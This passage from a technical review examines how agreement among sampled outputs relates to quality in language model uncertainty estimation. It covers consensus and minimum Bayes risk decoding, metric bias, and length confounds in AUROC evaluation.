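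The gains also come from base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while most people use instruct models. Dissimilarity between random samples worked far worse for the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B than for the base version. A combined score therefore needs to be tested again on the model and task it will be used for, and the test should include the probability of the delivered output alone.

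## Is the output that agrees most with the others the best one?

A filter decides which inputs get an answer, but the system must still choose one of the ten or twenty outputs it has sampled for each. Xiao and colleagues deliver the consensus output, on the assumption that the one that disagrees least with the rest is the closest to a mean. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas write the same rule in terms of similarity:

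consensus output = argmax_{yᵢ} Σ_{j≠i} [BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ) + BLEU(yⱼ, yᵢ)]

Argmax means the output yᵢ that gives the largest sum. BLEU variance requires the same scores, so finding the consensus output takes almost no extra computation.

The outputs "the drug reduced the risk of stroke", "the drug raised the risk of stroke" and "the medicine lowered stroke risk" have sums of 0.98, 0.98 and 0. The first two tie for the highest sum even though they contradict each other and the third agrees with the first.

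Strictly, the rule selects a kind of median rather than the output closest to the mean. The numbers 0, 0, 0, 4 and 10 have a mean of 2.8, and 4 is the closest to it. But 0 has the smallest total distance from the others, 14, compared with 18 for 4. Finding the number closest to the mean requires squaring the distances before adding them, which BLEU variance does but the selection rule does not. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas call their choice a median, though they concede the term is not mathematically correct. A median is probably the safer choice, because a few nonsensical outputs affect it less.

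### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The consensus rule is a case of *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, which picks the text with the highest expected similarity to draws from the model:

ŷ = argmax_h E_{y∼p(y|x)} [u(h, y)]

Here h is a candidate text, y is a random output of the model for input x, and u is a similarity measure. The "risk" is the expected dissimilarity, so the highest expected similarity is the lowest risk. The idea is older than neural translation: Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, trace it to speech recognition. In practice, the system draws N outputs and uses them both as candidates and as the texts for comparison:

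ŷ ≈ argmax_{hᵢ} (1/N) Σⱼ u(hᵢ, yⱼ)

If u is the sum of BLEU in both directions and the outputs come from a network with dropout on, the formula gives the consensus output. It also compares each output with itself, but that adds the same amount to every candidate.

MBR decoding often doesn't choose the most probable text. Suppose one translation has a probability of 0.3, and seven paraphrases of a different translation have 0.1 each. The paraphrases have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.1 to the first translation. The first translation has an expected similarity of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37, while each paraphrase has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.61, so MBR decoding chooses a paraphrase. If only identical texts counted as similar, it would choose the first translation.

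With few samples, the number of times a text appears is a poor guide to its probability. In *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) give an example in which two sentences with model probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 each appear twice among five samples. They propose weighting each distinct text by its probability instead of its count. In their tests, counting needed about twice as many samples to approximate the model's probabilities equally well. Fadeeva and colleagues later used probability weighting with beam search.

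### What must hold for the consensus to be good

Ideally, MBR decoding compares candidates with texts that people would write, as Jinnai and colleagues explain, but in practice it uses the model's outputs as a substitute. The consensus output is therefore a good choice if those outputs resemble what good human writers would produce and the similarity measure reflects what readers value.

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) tests the effect of using a model's other outputs in place of a human annotation, on the task of marking errors in translations. Choosing the candidate closest to a human annotation gave far better results than choosing the one closest to the model's other outputs. The test exaggerates the gap, because each item had only one human annotation and the choice could fit that annotator's habits. The result still suggests that the quality of the samples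 limits how well choosing by agreement works.

Kamigaito and colleagues analyse the error in a candidate's estimated quality. Let q be the quality a human would assign to it, uⱼ its similarity to sampled output j, and ū the average of the uⱼ. Then

(q − ū)² = average of (q − uⱼ)² − average of (ū − uⱼ)²

Kamigaito and colleagues call the first average bias and the second diversity. If q is 0.6 and two comparisons give 0.4 and 0.8, both averages are 0.04 and the error is 0. If both comparisons give 0.8, the bias is still 0.04 but the diversity is 0, so the error is 0.04. Varied samples help when their mistakes cancel out, but spreading the scores around the same ū does not help, because it raises both averages equally. Kamigaito and colleagues stress that bias and diversity are hard to improve together, and that more samples do not guarantee a better choice.

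### The theoretical guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put a limit on the possible loss. They define *regret* as the expected similarity to human texts of the best possible output, minus that of the output chosen from n samples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's texts and human texts, roughly the smallest average change that would turn one distribution into the other. The first two terms shrink as n grows. The first dominates when n is large, and halving it takes four times as many samples. W does not depend on n, so drawing more samples cannot make up for a model that writes differently from people.

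The proof assumes that similarity lies between 0 and 1 and is the inner product of two embeddings with at least 4 dimensions. It also assumes that similar texts get similar scores, and that the candidates and the comparison texts are the same random samples. Some versions of BERTScore meet the condition on similarity. COMET does not, and neither does one-way BLEU, because an inner product stays the same when the two texts are swapped. Adding the BLEU scores from both directions makes the measure symmetric, but that alone does not make it an inner product.

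The bound does not usefully limit regret at the sample sizes in common use. With n = 20 and δ = 0.1, the first term alone is 1.02, while regret cannot exceed 1. With embeddings of 768 dimensions, a common size, the second term is below 1 only when n exceeds about 2,570. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be tight, so actual regret may be far smaller. The result explains why more samples tend to help and why the benefit is limited, but it does not show that 20 samples are enough.

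An imperfect similarity measure adds another term to the bound, which depends on the largest error in the embeddings and also does not shrink with n. The two conditions for a good consensus correspond to the two parts of the bound that more sampling cannot remove.

### How much the consensus improves summaries

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas compared consensus summaries with the ordinary ones that the same models produce without dropout. The table gives ROUGE-1.

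| Collection and model | Ordinary | Consensus of 10 | Consensus of 20 | Gain with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 42.69 | 42.97 | 43.07 | 0.38 |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 44.90 | 44.93 | 45.32 | 0.42 |
| CNN/DM, BART | 42.32 | 42.65 | 42.76 | 0.44 |
| CNN/DM, PEGASUS | 41.68 | 42.04 | 42.25 | 0.57 |
| AESLC, PEGASUS | 35.97 | 36.36 | 36.41 | 0.44 |

The gains are all positive but small. XSum summaries average 23 words, so a gain of 0.4 points is roughly one more matching word in every ten summaries, and achieving it takes 20 beam searches per article. With ten outputs, PEGASUS gained only 0.03 on XSum. Removing the quarter of XSum articles with the highest BLEUVarN raised the average score for PEGASUS by 8%, compared with 0.9% for choosing the consensus output.

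The gains come mostly from inputs with high disagreement, which are the ones a filter would withhold. As Gidiotis and Tsoumakas removed the most uncertain texts, the advantage of the consensus shrank, and for the most certain 10–20% it fluctuated around zero. This is to be expected, since it hardly matters which of 20 nearly identical summaries the system delivers.

In both of their printed examples, the consensus scores higher than the ordinary summary, but agreement does not guarantee that the facts are right. For the football article, the consensus is "Torquay United have signed defender Myles Anderson and striker Ruairi Keating", which scores 62.5. The ordinary summary scores 52.6 and adds that both players signed until the end of the season, although Anderson's deal is permanent according to the reference. The consensus is better here, but partly by luck, because the defender is Myles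 in three of the ten outputs and Lewis in three others, and one output is identical to the winner except for that name. For the article about the hotel executive, the consensus scores 22.2 and the ordinary summary 21.8. The executive is John Choe in the consensus but Choe Peng Sum in the reference, which also tells a different story.

### Using several models, and abstaining

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, extend the method to uncertainty about the model itself. They draw outputs from several versions θ of a network and pick the candidate with the highest similarity to all of them:

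ŷ = argmax_h Σ_θ Σ_{y from θ} u(y, h)

The consensus of dropout outputs has the same form, with each dropout mask as one version. Daheim and colleagues get their versions in two other ways. They either train four networks separately or use a training method that learns a range of plausible values for each parameter and draw four networks from it. They try comparing each candidate with every output, and also comparing it only with outputs from its own network. With four networks, the second method takes a quarter as many comparisons.

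The next table gives BLEU scores for English-to-German translation when every candidate was compared with every output. The number of comparisons is the same within each column.

| Source of the outputs | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | Smaller model, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 19.73 | 24.30 |
| Four versions from one training run | 20.89 | 24.31 |
| Four separately trained networks | 21.24 | 24.70 |

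Versions from a single training run gave most of the gain for the fine-tuned model but none for the model trained from scratch. Daheim and colleagues found that improvements were larger when the networks' outputs were more diverse. These results suggest that dropout, which also varies a single trained network, may help less than training separate networks, although Daheim and colleagues did not test dropout.

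Summaries improved less consistently. On XSum, a single network with ordinary training scored 33.63 on ROUGE-1, higher than any combination of several networks. But one combination raised the score from 27.5 to 32.9 on an automatic test of factual consistency.

The same calculation can also tell a system to abstain, when even the chosen output has low expected similarity to the others. Daheim and colleagues tested two scores on German-to-English translation:

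- the chosen output's similarity to all the outputs, max_h Σ_y u(y, h)
- the total over all candidates, Σ_h Σ_y u(y, h)

Daheim and colleagues used BLEU to measure similarity in this test, so the total is essentially the same as lexical similarity. The consensus output's score and the total both worked, and the total worked slightly better. In contrast, Lin and colleagues and Fadeeva and colleagues found that comparing the delivered answer with the samples usually worked better than averaging over all pairs. A likely reason for the difference is that Daheim and colleagues always deliver the consensus, whose score is close to the total, whereas an answer from a separate run can be very different from the samples.

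The sampling method mattered more than the choice of score. With random samples, even a single network gave a useful signal, and several networks gave a better one. With beam search, abstention failed completely for a single network. Beam search tends to return close variants of one text, so high similarity between them probably provides little information about the input. Using several separately trained networks made the signal much more reliable.

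### Ranking inputs and ranking candidates

The retention curves and the results for CoCoA in the previous section support the claim that agreement shows which inputs a model handles well. They don't support the claim that agreement shows which output for a given input is best, although researchers often treat the two claims as one. The following invented scores show how much the two claims can differ.

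| Input | Output | Average similarity to the other two | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Easy | 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Across all six outputs, similarity and quality have a correlation of 0.95. A filter would correctly reject the hard input, but the output that agrees most with the others is the worst of the three for both inputs.

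In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) used the same data to test disagreement as a predictor of quality and agreement as a way to choose an output. They drew 20 outputs per input from each of four language models. For Finnish-to-English translation, they measured disagreement as the average distance of the outputs' embeddings from their centre. This measure predicted quality better than the seven other uncertainty scores they tried, including CoCoA. But choosing the sampled translation with the lowest average distance to the others did not improve on beam search. For each of the four models, the two methods had the same COMET score to three decimal places.

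That tie is weaker evidence against the consensus than it seems, because a single random sample also scored within 0.002 of beam search, so the candidates differed little in quality. Similarly, on TriviaQA, where outputs are short answers and the consensus is the most common one, its error rate was within half a percentage point of beam search's for every model. The most common answer is usually the one that beam search finds.

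Tomov and colleagues also prove a result that supports ranking inputs but not candidates. Suppose that a question has a single true answer t, and let R(h) be the average distance of the model's outputs from an answer h. Then

min_h R(h) ≤ R(t)

because t cannot have a lower average distance than the answer with the lowest. If six of ten outputs are "Paris" and the rest are all different, the minimum is 0.4, so at least 40% of the outputs must be wrong. High disagreement therefore guarantees that the model errs often on this input. It does not show which output is right, and "Paris" may well be. Low disagreement guarantees nothing, since R(t) can be large even when the minimum is 0.

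### Bias toward the similarity measure

An output can get the highest agreement score because it is good or because it has features that the similarity measure overrates. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs and chose among them with many measures. On every measure that compares two texts, the translations chosen with that measure scored highest.

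Choosing with BLEU raised the BLEU score from 26.4 for greedy outputs to 27.1, but the scores from COMET and BLEURT, another model trained to imitate human ratings, stayed at 85.2 and 77.3. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports that MBR decoding with word-overlap measures rarely improves the score on any measure. The ROUGE gains of Gidiotis and Tsoumakas may also come from choosing outputs by word overlap, because BLEU and ROUGE both count shared words.

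Trained measures have the same problem on a larger scale. On MetricX, which predicts how serious a translation's errors are (lower is better), greedy outputs averaged 1.58 and outputs chosen with MetricX averaged 0.66, but the BLEU score of the chosen outputs fell to 18.1. When Kovacs and colleagues asked raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, choosing with a single trained measure was no better overall than greedy decoding. They suggest the method may favour fluent but inaccurate translations. Earlier studies they cite found that raters preferred MBR outputs, so the human evidence is mixed.

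The best remedy tested was to rank the candidates separately by several measures and choose the one with the best average rank. According to the raters, this did significantly better than greedy decoding. But some of the measures score a translation against its source sentence rather than against other samples, so the improvement does not come from agreement alone.

Sampling more outputs can make the bias worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a candidate that the measure overrates. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports this for translation and finds the same bias in summarisation. This complicates the evidence that more sampling helps. Kamigaito and colleagues scored outputs with the same measure they had used to choose them. When they increased the number of comparison texts from 4 to 64, the average score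 rose from 54.2 to 56.1 on XSum and from 85.7 to 85.9 for English-to-German translation.

### Losing a rare but better output

Even with a perfect similarity measure, choosing the output that agrees most with the others tends to reject a good output if the model produces a bad one more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.3, one particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.5, and other answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time. As the number of samples grows, that wrong answer becomes almost certain to be the most common, so the consensus is right less and less often. More sampling makes the consensus more likely to match the model's most probable output, which helps only when that output is good.

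With longer texts, the output that agrees most with the others can also be an unwanted compromise. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Five of the six outputs do one or the other, and the sixth combines some instructions with a line for an email. Standard MBR decoding picks the sixth because it resembles both the instructions and the emails.

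To measure how often this problem occurs, they took 3,000 prompts and generated 25 responses of each of several kinds, such as sentences, paragraphs, lists and tables, for each prompt. They then checked whether the response that agreed most with all the others also agreed most with those of its own kind. It did in 36% of cases when agreement was measured with BERTScore and in 48% with BLEURT. When all the responses of one kind were ranked by overall agreement and by agreement within that kind, the average correlations between the two rankings were only 0.08 and 0.14, respectively. These figures show that the choice depends heavily on which other kinds of response are in the sample, though they do not measure quality directly.

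Eikema and colleagues tried three remedies: ignoring similarities below a threshold, choosing only within the largest group, and giving more weight to comparisons between responses of the same kind. On single-turn prompts from MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by another language model. The test has only 80 prompts, so the gain amounts to 11 prompts. On two other tests, the threshold slightly lowered the win rate.

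Tomov and colleagues combine several outputs when they can, instead of choosing one. For questions with more than one answer, they include every item that appears in at least half of the outputs. With Gemma 3 4B, the average number of wrong or missing items was 0.89 for beam search, 0.84 for the consensus output and 0.73 for the combined answer. As with the summaries, the gains were largest where the outputs varied most. But part of the improvement comes from leaving items out. For example, if three outputs each name a different ocean, the combined answer is empty. On a score that balances wrong items against missing ones, the combined answer was only slightly better than the consensus output (0.576 against 0.570). The rule also drops less common correct answers, such as an item that appears in only four outputs out of ten.

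## Are the reported correlations produced by the way quality is scored?

Xiao and colleagues used BLEU both to compare sampled translations with one another and to compare the delivered translation with a human reference. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas measured disagreement between summaries with BLEU and their quality with ROUGE. These scores all count shared words, so they may be affected by the same features of a text. Disagreement and measured quality could then rise and fall together even if neither reflects how good the text is.

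The number of good ways to word an output can affect both disagreement and the quality score. Suppose the output for an input can be worded in k equally good ways that share no words, and the model and the person who writes the reference each pick one at random. Two sampled outputs match with probability 1/k, and an output matches the reference with the same probability. If quality is scored by similarity to the reference, then for inputs with one, two and four good wordings, the average similarity between samples is 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the average quality score is the same. Disagreement then predicts the quality score even though every output is equally good.

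Length can have a similar effect, because changing one word lowers BLEU more in a short text than in a long one, whether the text is compared with another sampled output or with a reference. Copying may also matter for summaries, because a model that copies sentences from the article can vary its output less, and its summaries also match references that reuse the article's words. Several of the studies below test length, but none test copying.

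### Random errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how mistakes in a quality score affect AUROC. Let a be the share of outputs labeled correct that really are correct, and b the share of outputs labeled incorrect that really are incorrect. If the mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

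measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The factor a + b − 1 depends only on the quality score, so it moves every uncertainty method's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion and, as long as it is positive, keeps the methods in the same order. If a and b are both 0.8, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.68, and one with 0.70 has 0.62. In a small test set, chance can still reverse the order of two methods with similar AUROCs.

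*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar but simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability p. In it, the measured AUROC equals the true AUROC times (1 − 2p), plus p. The two formulas agree when half the outputs are correct. If 80% are correct and p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.70, but the simpler formula gives 0.74.

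Scoring mistakes do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score, such as length. Suppose there are 100 answers, 50 correct and 50 incorrect, with 25 short and 25 long answers in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If a quality score wrongly rejects 10 of the long correct answers and wrongly accepts 10 of the short incorrect ones, it labels 50 answers correct, of which 35 are short, and 50 incorrect, of which 35 are long. Treating long answers as uncertain and counting ties as half, the measured AUROC of length is 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.70.

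| Uncertainty score | True AUROC | 20% of labels wrong at random | 20% of labels wrong because of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative score, unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Length of the answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The useless score now ranks above the informative one, and a larger test set would not correct the order. The bias can also lower a method's measured AUROC, which would be 0.30 for a method that treated short answers as uncertain.

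### Length in question answering

To test whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues evaluated eight uncertainty methods on four question datasets and four models, and changed only the quality score. The seven scores they compared were of three kinds. Some count words shared with a reference answer, some compare embeddings, and some use a *judging model*, which labels whether the answer agrees with the reference. The uncertainty methods included sequence probability, semantic entropy and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. None of the eight methods measured word overlap between sampled outputs, so the study is only indirect evidence about BLEU variance.

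The ranking of the methods depended on how quality was scored. Answer length, which the researchers added as a baseline, was competitive when quality was scored by word overlap or embeddings but came last when models judged quality.

ROUGE-L can produce such a correlation because it gives long answers low scores when the reference answer is short. The researchers had asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", while reference answers are often only a word or two. The usual form of ROUGE-L, called F1, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. An answer of L words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(L + 1), so "Paris" scores 1 and "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. Researchers have counted answers as correct above thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which limit correct answers to 19, 5 and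 3 words when the reference is one word. The probability of a whole answer also falls with each added token, so long answers tend to be rated uncertain by that measure and wrong by ROUGE-L.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people check each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The two judging models agreed most with the raters, followed by ROUGE-L recall when an answer had to contain all of the reference to count as correct. These three scores also gave more consistent rankings of the uncertainty methods. Recall does not penalise extra words, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

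*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) includes methods closer to disagreement, such as EigenScore, which measures the spread of a network's internal representations of ten sampled answers. The next table compares the average AUROC of EigenScore, semantic entropy and perplexity on three question datasets, with labels from either ROUGE-L or GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Perplexity reflects the average improbability of an answer's tokens.

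| Model and method | Correlation with length | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama, perplexity | 0.84 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Mistral, EigenScore | 0.89 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, perplexity | −0.42 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore depends more on answer length than semantic entropy does, and its AUROC falls more when a judge replaces ROUGE-L. But length is probably not the only source of error that ROUGE-L shares with these measures, because it does not explain the perplexity results. With Mistral, perplexity was lower for long answers, so a bias against long answers should have reduced its AUROC under ROUGE-L, yet its AUROC was much higher under ROUGE-L than under the judge.

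The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. On one dataset, AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and their verdicts agreed far better with the judge (0.72) than with ROUGE-L (0.14). The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two scores conflicted, so the gap would be smaller on a random selection.

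*The Illusion of Progress* contradicts Santilli and colleagues by finding that length remained useful even when a model judged the answers. When the prompt contained five example answers, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Incorrect answers tended to be longer. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who averaged over several judges, likewise found that the length of the delivered answer was among the three best methods on 31% of their question-answering tests. Santilli and colleagues asked for exactly one sentence, which may have made length less informative.

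A correlation with length is not always spurious. Even the standard deviation of the sampled answers' lengths, a crude measure of disagreement that doesn't take their wording into account, had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama, though only 0.61 for Mistral. The relevant test is whether disagreement predicts quality better than length alone.

One way to separate the two comes from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the output's length |y|, and keep only what the line does not explain:

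corrected score = u − (α|y| + β)

When quality changes with length, they fit a second line relating quality to length and add that part of the trend back. This step requires quality scores for some outputs. A straight line also cannot remove every effect of length. In the German test of Xiao and colleagues, BLEU variance was lowest for mid-length outputs, and most of that dip would remain after the correction.

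### Summaries under 31 quality scores

Santilli and colleagues left out summarisation because even people struggle to judge objectively whether a summary is correct. A year earlier, He and colleagues tested 14 uncertainty methods against 31 quality scores on summaries from BART, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The scores covered relevance, consistency, coherence, fluency and overall quality. They did not try every method on every model, and their results for lexical similarity come only from GPT-3.5.

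The choice of quality score changed the ranking of the methods. On XSum, ROUGE-L ranked the four methods tried with GPT-3.5 in the reverse of the order produced by one of GPT-3.5's own overall grades. The next table gives the PRR of lexical similarity under some of the scores. SummaC compares texts sentence by sentence, and UniEval is a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary's quality.

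| Quality score | Emails (AESLC) | News (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Consistency, SummaC | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Consistency, UniEval | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Consistency, GPT-3.5 compares with the source text | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Consistency, GPT-3.5 compares with the reference | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Average of 30 scores | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Four of these rows use metrics that are supposed to measure the same quality, yet their values on XSum range from −0.12 to 0.48. Researchers would conclude that lexical similarity works well on news summaries if they used only UniEval, but that it is worse than chance if they used only SummaC.

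It is also unclear how much the sampled summaries could vary. He and colleagues state that they set the temperature to 0 to limit diversity, but they do not explain how they drew the outputs for lexical similarity. The outputs must have differed somewhat, because if those for each article had been identical, every article would have had the same score, and a PRR of 0.48 over thousands of articles would be practically impossible. The public LM-Polygraph software, on which the researchers based their methods, may have drawn the outputs at another temperature. Until the temperature is known, the values near zero are weak evidence against disagreement as a measure of quality, since they could reflect too little variation among the outputs.

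He and colleagues also used 100 dialogue summaries in which people had marked seven types of error, including invented information, faulty reasoning and contradictions. They conclude that current methods struggle to achieve a positive PRR across these types. This is true of three of the four methods they tested, which averaged −0.08, −0.17 and −0.18. The fourth, lexical similarity, averaged 0.21. Its PRR was −0.18 for contradictions but positive for the other six types, ranging from 0.03 for subtle shifts in meaning to 0.55 for opinions stated as facts.

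These figures can change greatly with the ranking of a single summary. If only two of 100 summaries contain a given type of error, moving one of them from the most uncertain rank to the least uncertain changes PRR by about 1. One published value is −1.12, but the formula He and colleagues print cannot give a value below −1, so their software probably calculated PRR differently.

On the same 100 summaries, lexical similarity had a PRR of 0.33 when ROUGE-L supplied the quality scores, compared with an average of 0.21 against the human annotations. ROUGE-L averaged −0.26 when used to predict those annotations. A shared bias toward certain wordings in lexical similarity and ROUGE-L would produce this pattern, but 100 summaries are too few to establish it. All 15 automatic scores in this comparison had negative averages against the annotations, which is also a reason not to rely on them to reject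 an uncertainty method.

### Evidence that does not rely on word overlap

The best evidence against shared bias comes from translation. Of 14 uncertainty studies that Ielanskyi and colleagues list, only two measured quality by human judgement alone. In one of these, by Fomicheva and colleagues, lexical similarity between outputs generated with dropout had an average correlation of 0.48 with professional translators' ratings. The raters did not count words shared with a reference, so a common preference for particular wordings cannot explain this result in the way it could explain a correlation between BLEU variance and BLEU.

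Length is also unlikely to explain results based on learned translation scores such as COMET. Vashurin and colleagues checked three of these scores on translations from Llama 3.1 8B and found almost no linear relation with output length. They point out that the length of a translation depends mostly on the length of its source sentence.

In the original study of BLEU variance, Xiao and colleagues argue that it is not simply a measure of length, because its relation to length changes with the input. On Dutch it rose steadily with length, without the dip for mid-length outputs seen on German. BLEU variance also far outperformed a filter that kept the shortest sentences.

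That filter was easy to beat, because the shortest fifth of the outputs scored worse than a random selection. Even so, the published figures suggest that length explains only a small part of the gain. They imply that the second-shortest fifth alone scored around 34, about two points above a random selection, so choosing the best range of lengths might gain a few points. Selecting by BLEU variance gained 10.8. This comparison does not settle the worry about wording, because quality was still scored with BLEU.

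Tasks whose answers a program can check provide further support. Lexical similarity predicted correct answers to the school mathematics problems in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, and word overlap predicted which database queries were correct in tests by Bhattacharjya and colleagues. Length may contribute to the correlation in mathematics, where Vashurin and colleagues found that longer outputs were less accurate. They attribute this to harder problems needing more steps, which would make length a real sign of risk.

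Summarisation has no comparable evidence. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas reported large ROUGE gains, but they measured both disagreement and quality by word overlap, and the human annotations used by He and colleagues cover only 100 summaries. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, replacing ROUGE-L with AlignScore on XSum lowered the PRR of lexical similarity for one model and raised it for the other. Scoring quality by word overlap therefore does not always make disagreement look like a better measure of quality, but the true strength of the relation between the two is unknown.

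AlignScore may not remove the effect of length either. Vashurin and colleagues found that AlignScores rise slightly with the length of XSum summaries. Longer summaries could therefore have lower BLEU variance and higher AlignScores even if they are no more accurate. A convincing test would need human ratings of many more summaries, with controls for length and for how much of each summary the model copied.

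### Judging models have biases too

Santilli and colleagues recommend judging models as the best available way to score question answering, but advise researchers to check them against human ratings before using them on a new task. A judging model's score can change with the prompt, the choice of model, and chance, because its output is also sampled. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judging model, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04. That gives a 95% margin of about ±0.08, which is as large as many of the differences between methods.

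One proposal is to calculate AUROC separately for each of several judges and average the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. Averaging also makes it harder to choose a flattering score. Deliberately picking the most favourable quality score for each method put semantic entropy among the top three on 33% of the tests instead of 13%, and perplexity on 44% instead of 13%. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for one style of writing.

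A judge may also share errors with the uncertainty method. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely when one model serves in both roles. AlignScore could also share errors with entailment measures of disagreement, because its training data include natural language inference, the task for which entailment classifiers are built. Shared errors might help explain why entailment measures did well in the LM-Polygraph benchmark on TriviaQA and CoQA, where AlignScore was used to score quality, but badly on mathematics, where outputs were scored on their final answer. Another possible explanation is that the entailment classifier handles mathematics badly.

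Judges that compare an output with a reference are less suitable when many different outputs are acceptable. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested them on a task that accepts any text meeting certain constraints, such as a required structure. A program can check the constraints exactly, and a valid text may have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact check.

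## When do outputs differ although they are good?

A disagreement score gives a false alarm when the sampled outputs differ but are all good. Paraphrase is the easiest case to fix, because the outputs differ only in wording. False alarms are harder to avoid when a question has several correct answers. In stories and conversation, too little variety may be a fault.

### The same meaning in other words

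Word-overlap measures count paraphrases as disagreement, as they did for the sentences about the drug and stroke. The problem is common in translation. Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, point out that even good translation models spread their probability over many wordings, and that the most probable ones are usually close in meaning. They propose the score

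S3E = −E_y [log E_{y′} S(y, y′)]

where y and y′ are independent outputs and S is their similarity, from 0 to 1. If S is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the score is ordinary entropy. Suppose a model has ten equally probable translations of a sentence, all with the same meaning. Their ordinary entropy is log 10, or 2.30. If S gives each pair of paraphrases 0.9, the average similarity is 0.91 and the score falls to 0.09.

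To test the score, Cheng and Vlachos drew 128 translations of each sentence. They measured similarity either with chrF++, which counts shared runs of characters and words, or with sentence embeddings. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the score and the estimated quality of the delivered translation. The quality estimates come from CometKiwi, a trained model that doesn't require a reference translation.

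| Score | English–German | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.567 |
| chrF++ | 0.138 | 0.399 | 0.440 |
| chrF++, rescaled | 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.591 |
| Embeddings | 0.304 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Embeddings, rescaled | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.676 |

Embedding similarity did better than chrF++ in every column, but only its rescaled version clearly beat ordinary entropy for all three language pairs. Rescaling raises each similarity to a power that works well on a separate set of sentences. It helps because two random translations of one sentence often have an embedding similarity above 0.8, so good and bad agreement get similar scores. For English–German the best power was about 400, which turns a similarity of 0.99 into 0.02. After rescaling, paraphrases therefore count as similar only if their embeddings are almost identical.

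CometKiwi and the embeddings may share some biases, since both come from pretrained language models. Cheng and Vlachos also tested against human ratings of translations from other systems. For Estonian, a translation's embedding similarity to the samples correlated with the ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.57 for the best score based on token probabilities. For English–German, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.42. This second test did not include chrF++, so the direct evidence that comparing meaning works better than comparing word overlap depends on CometKiwi.

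### Several correct answers

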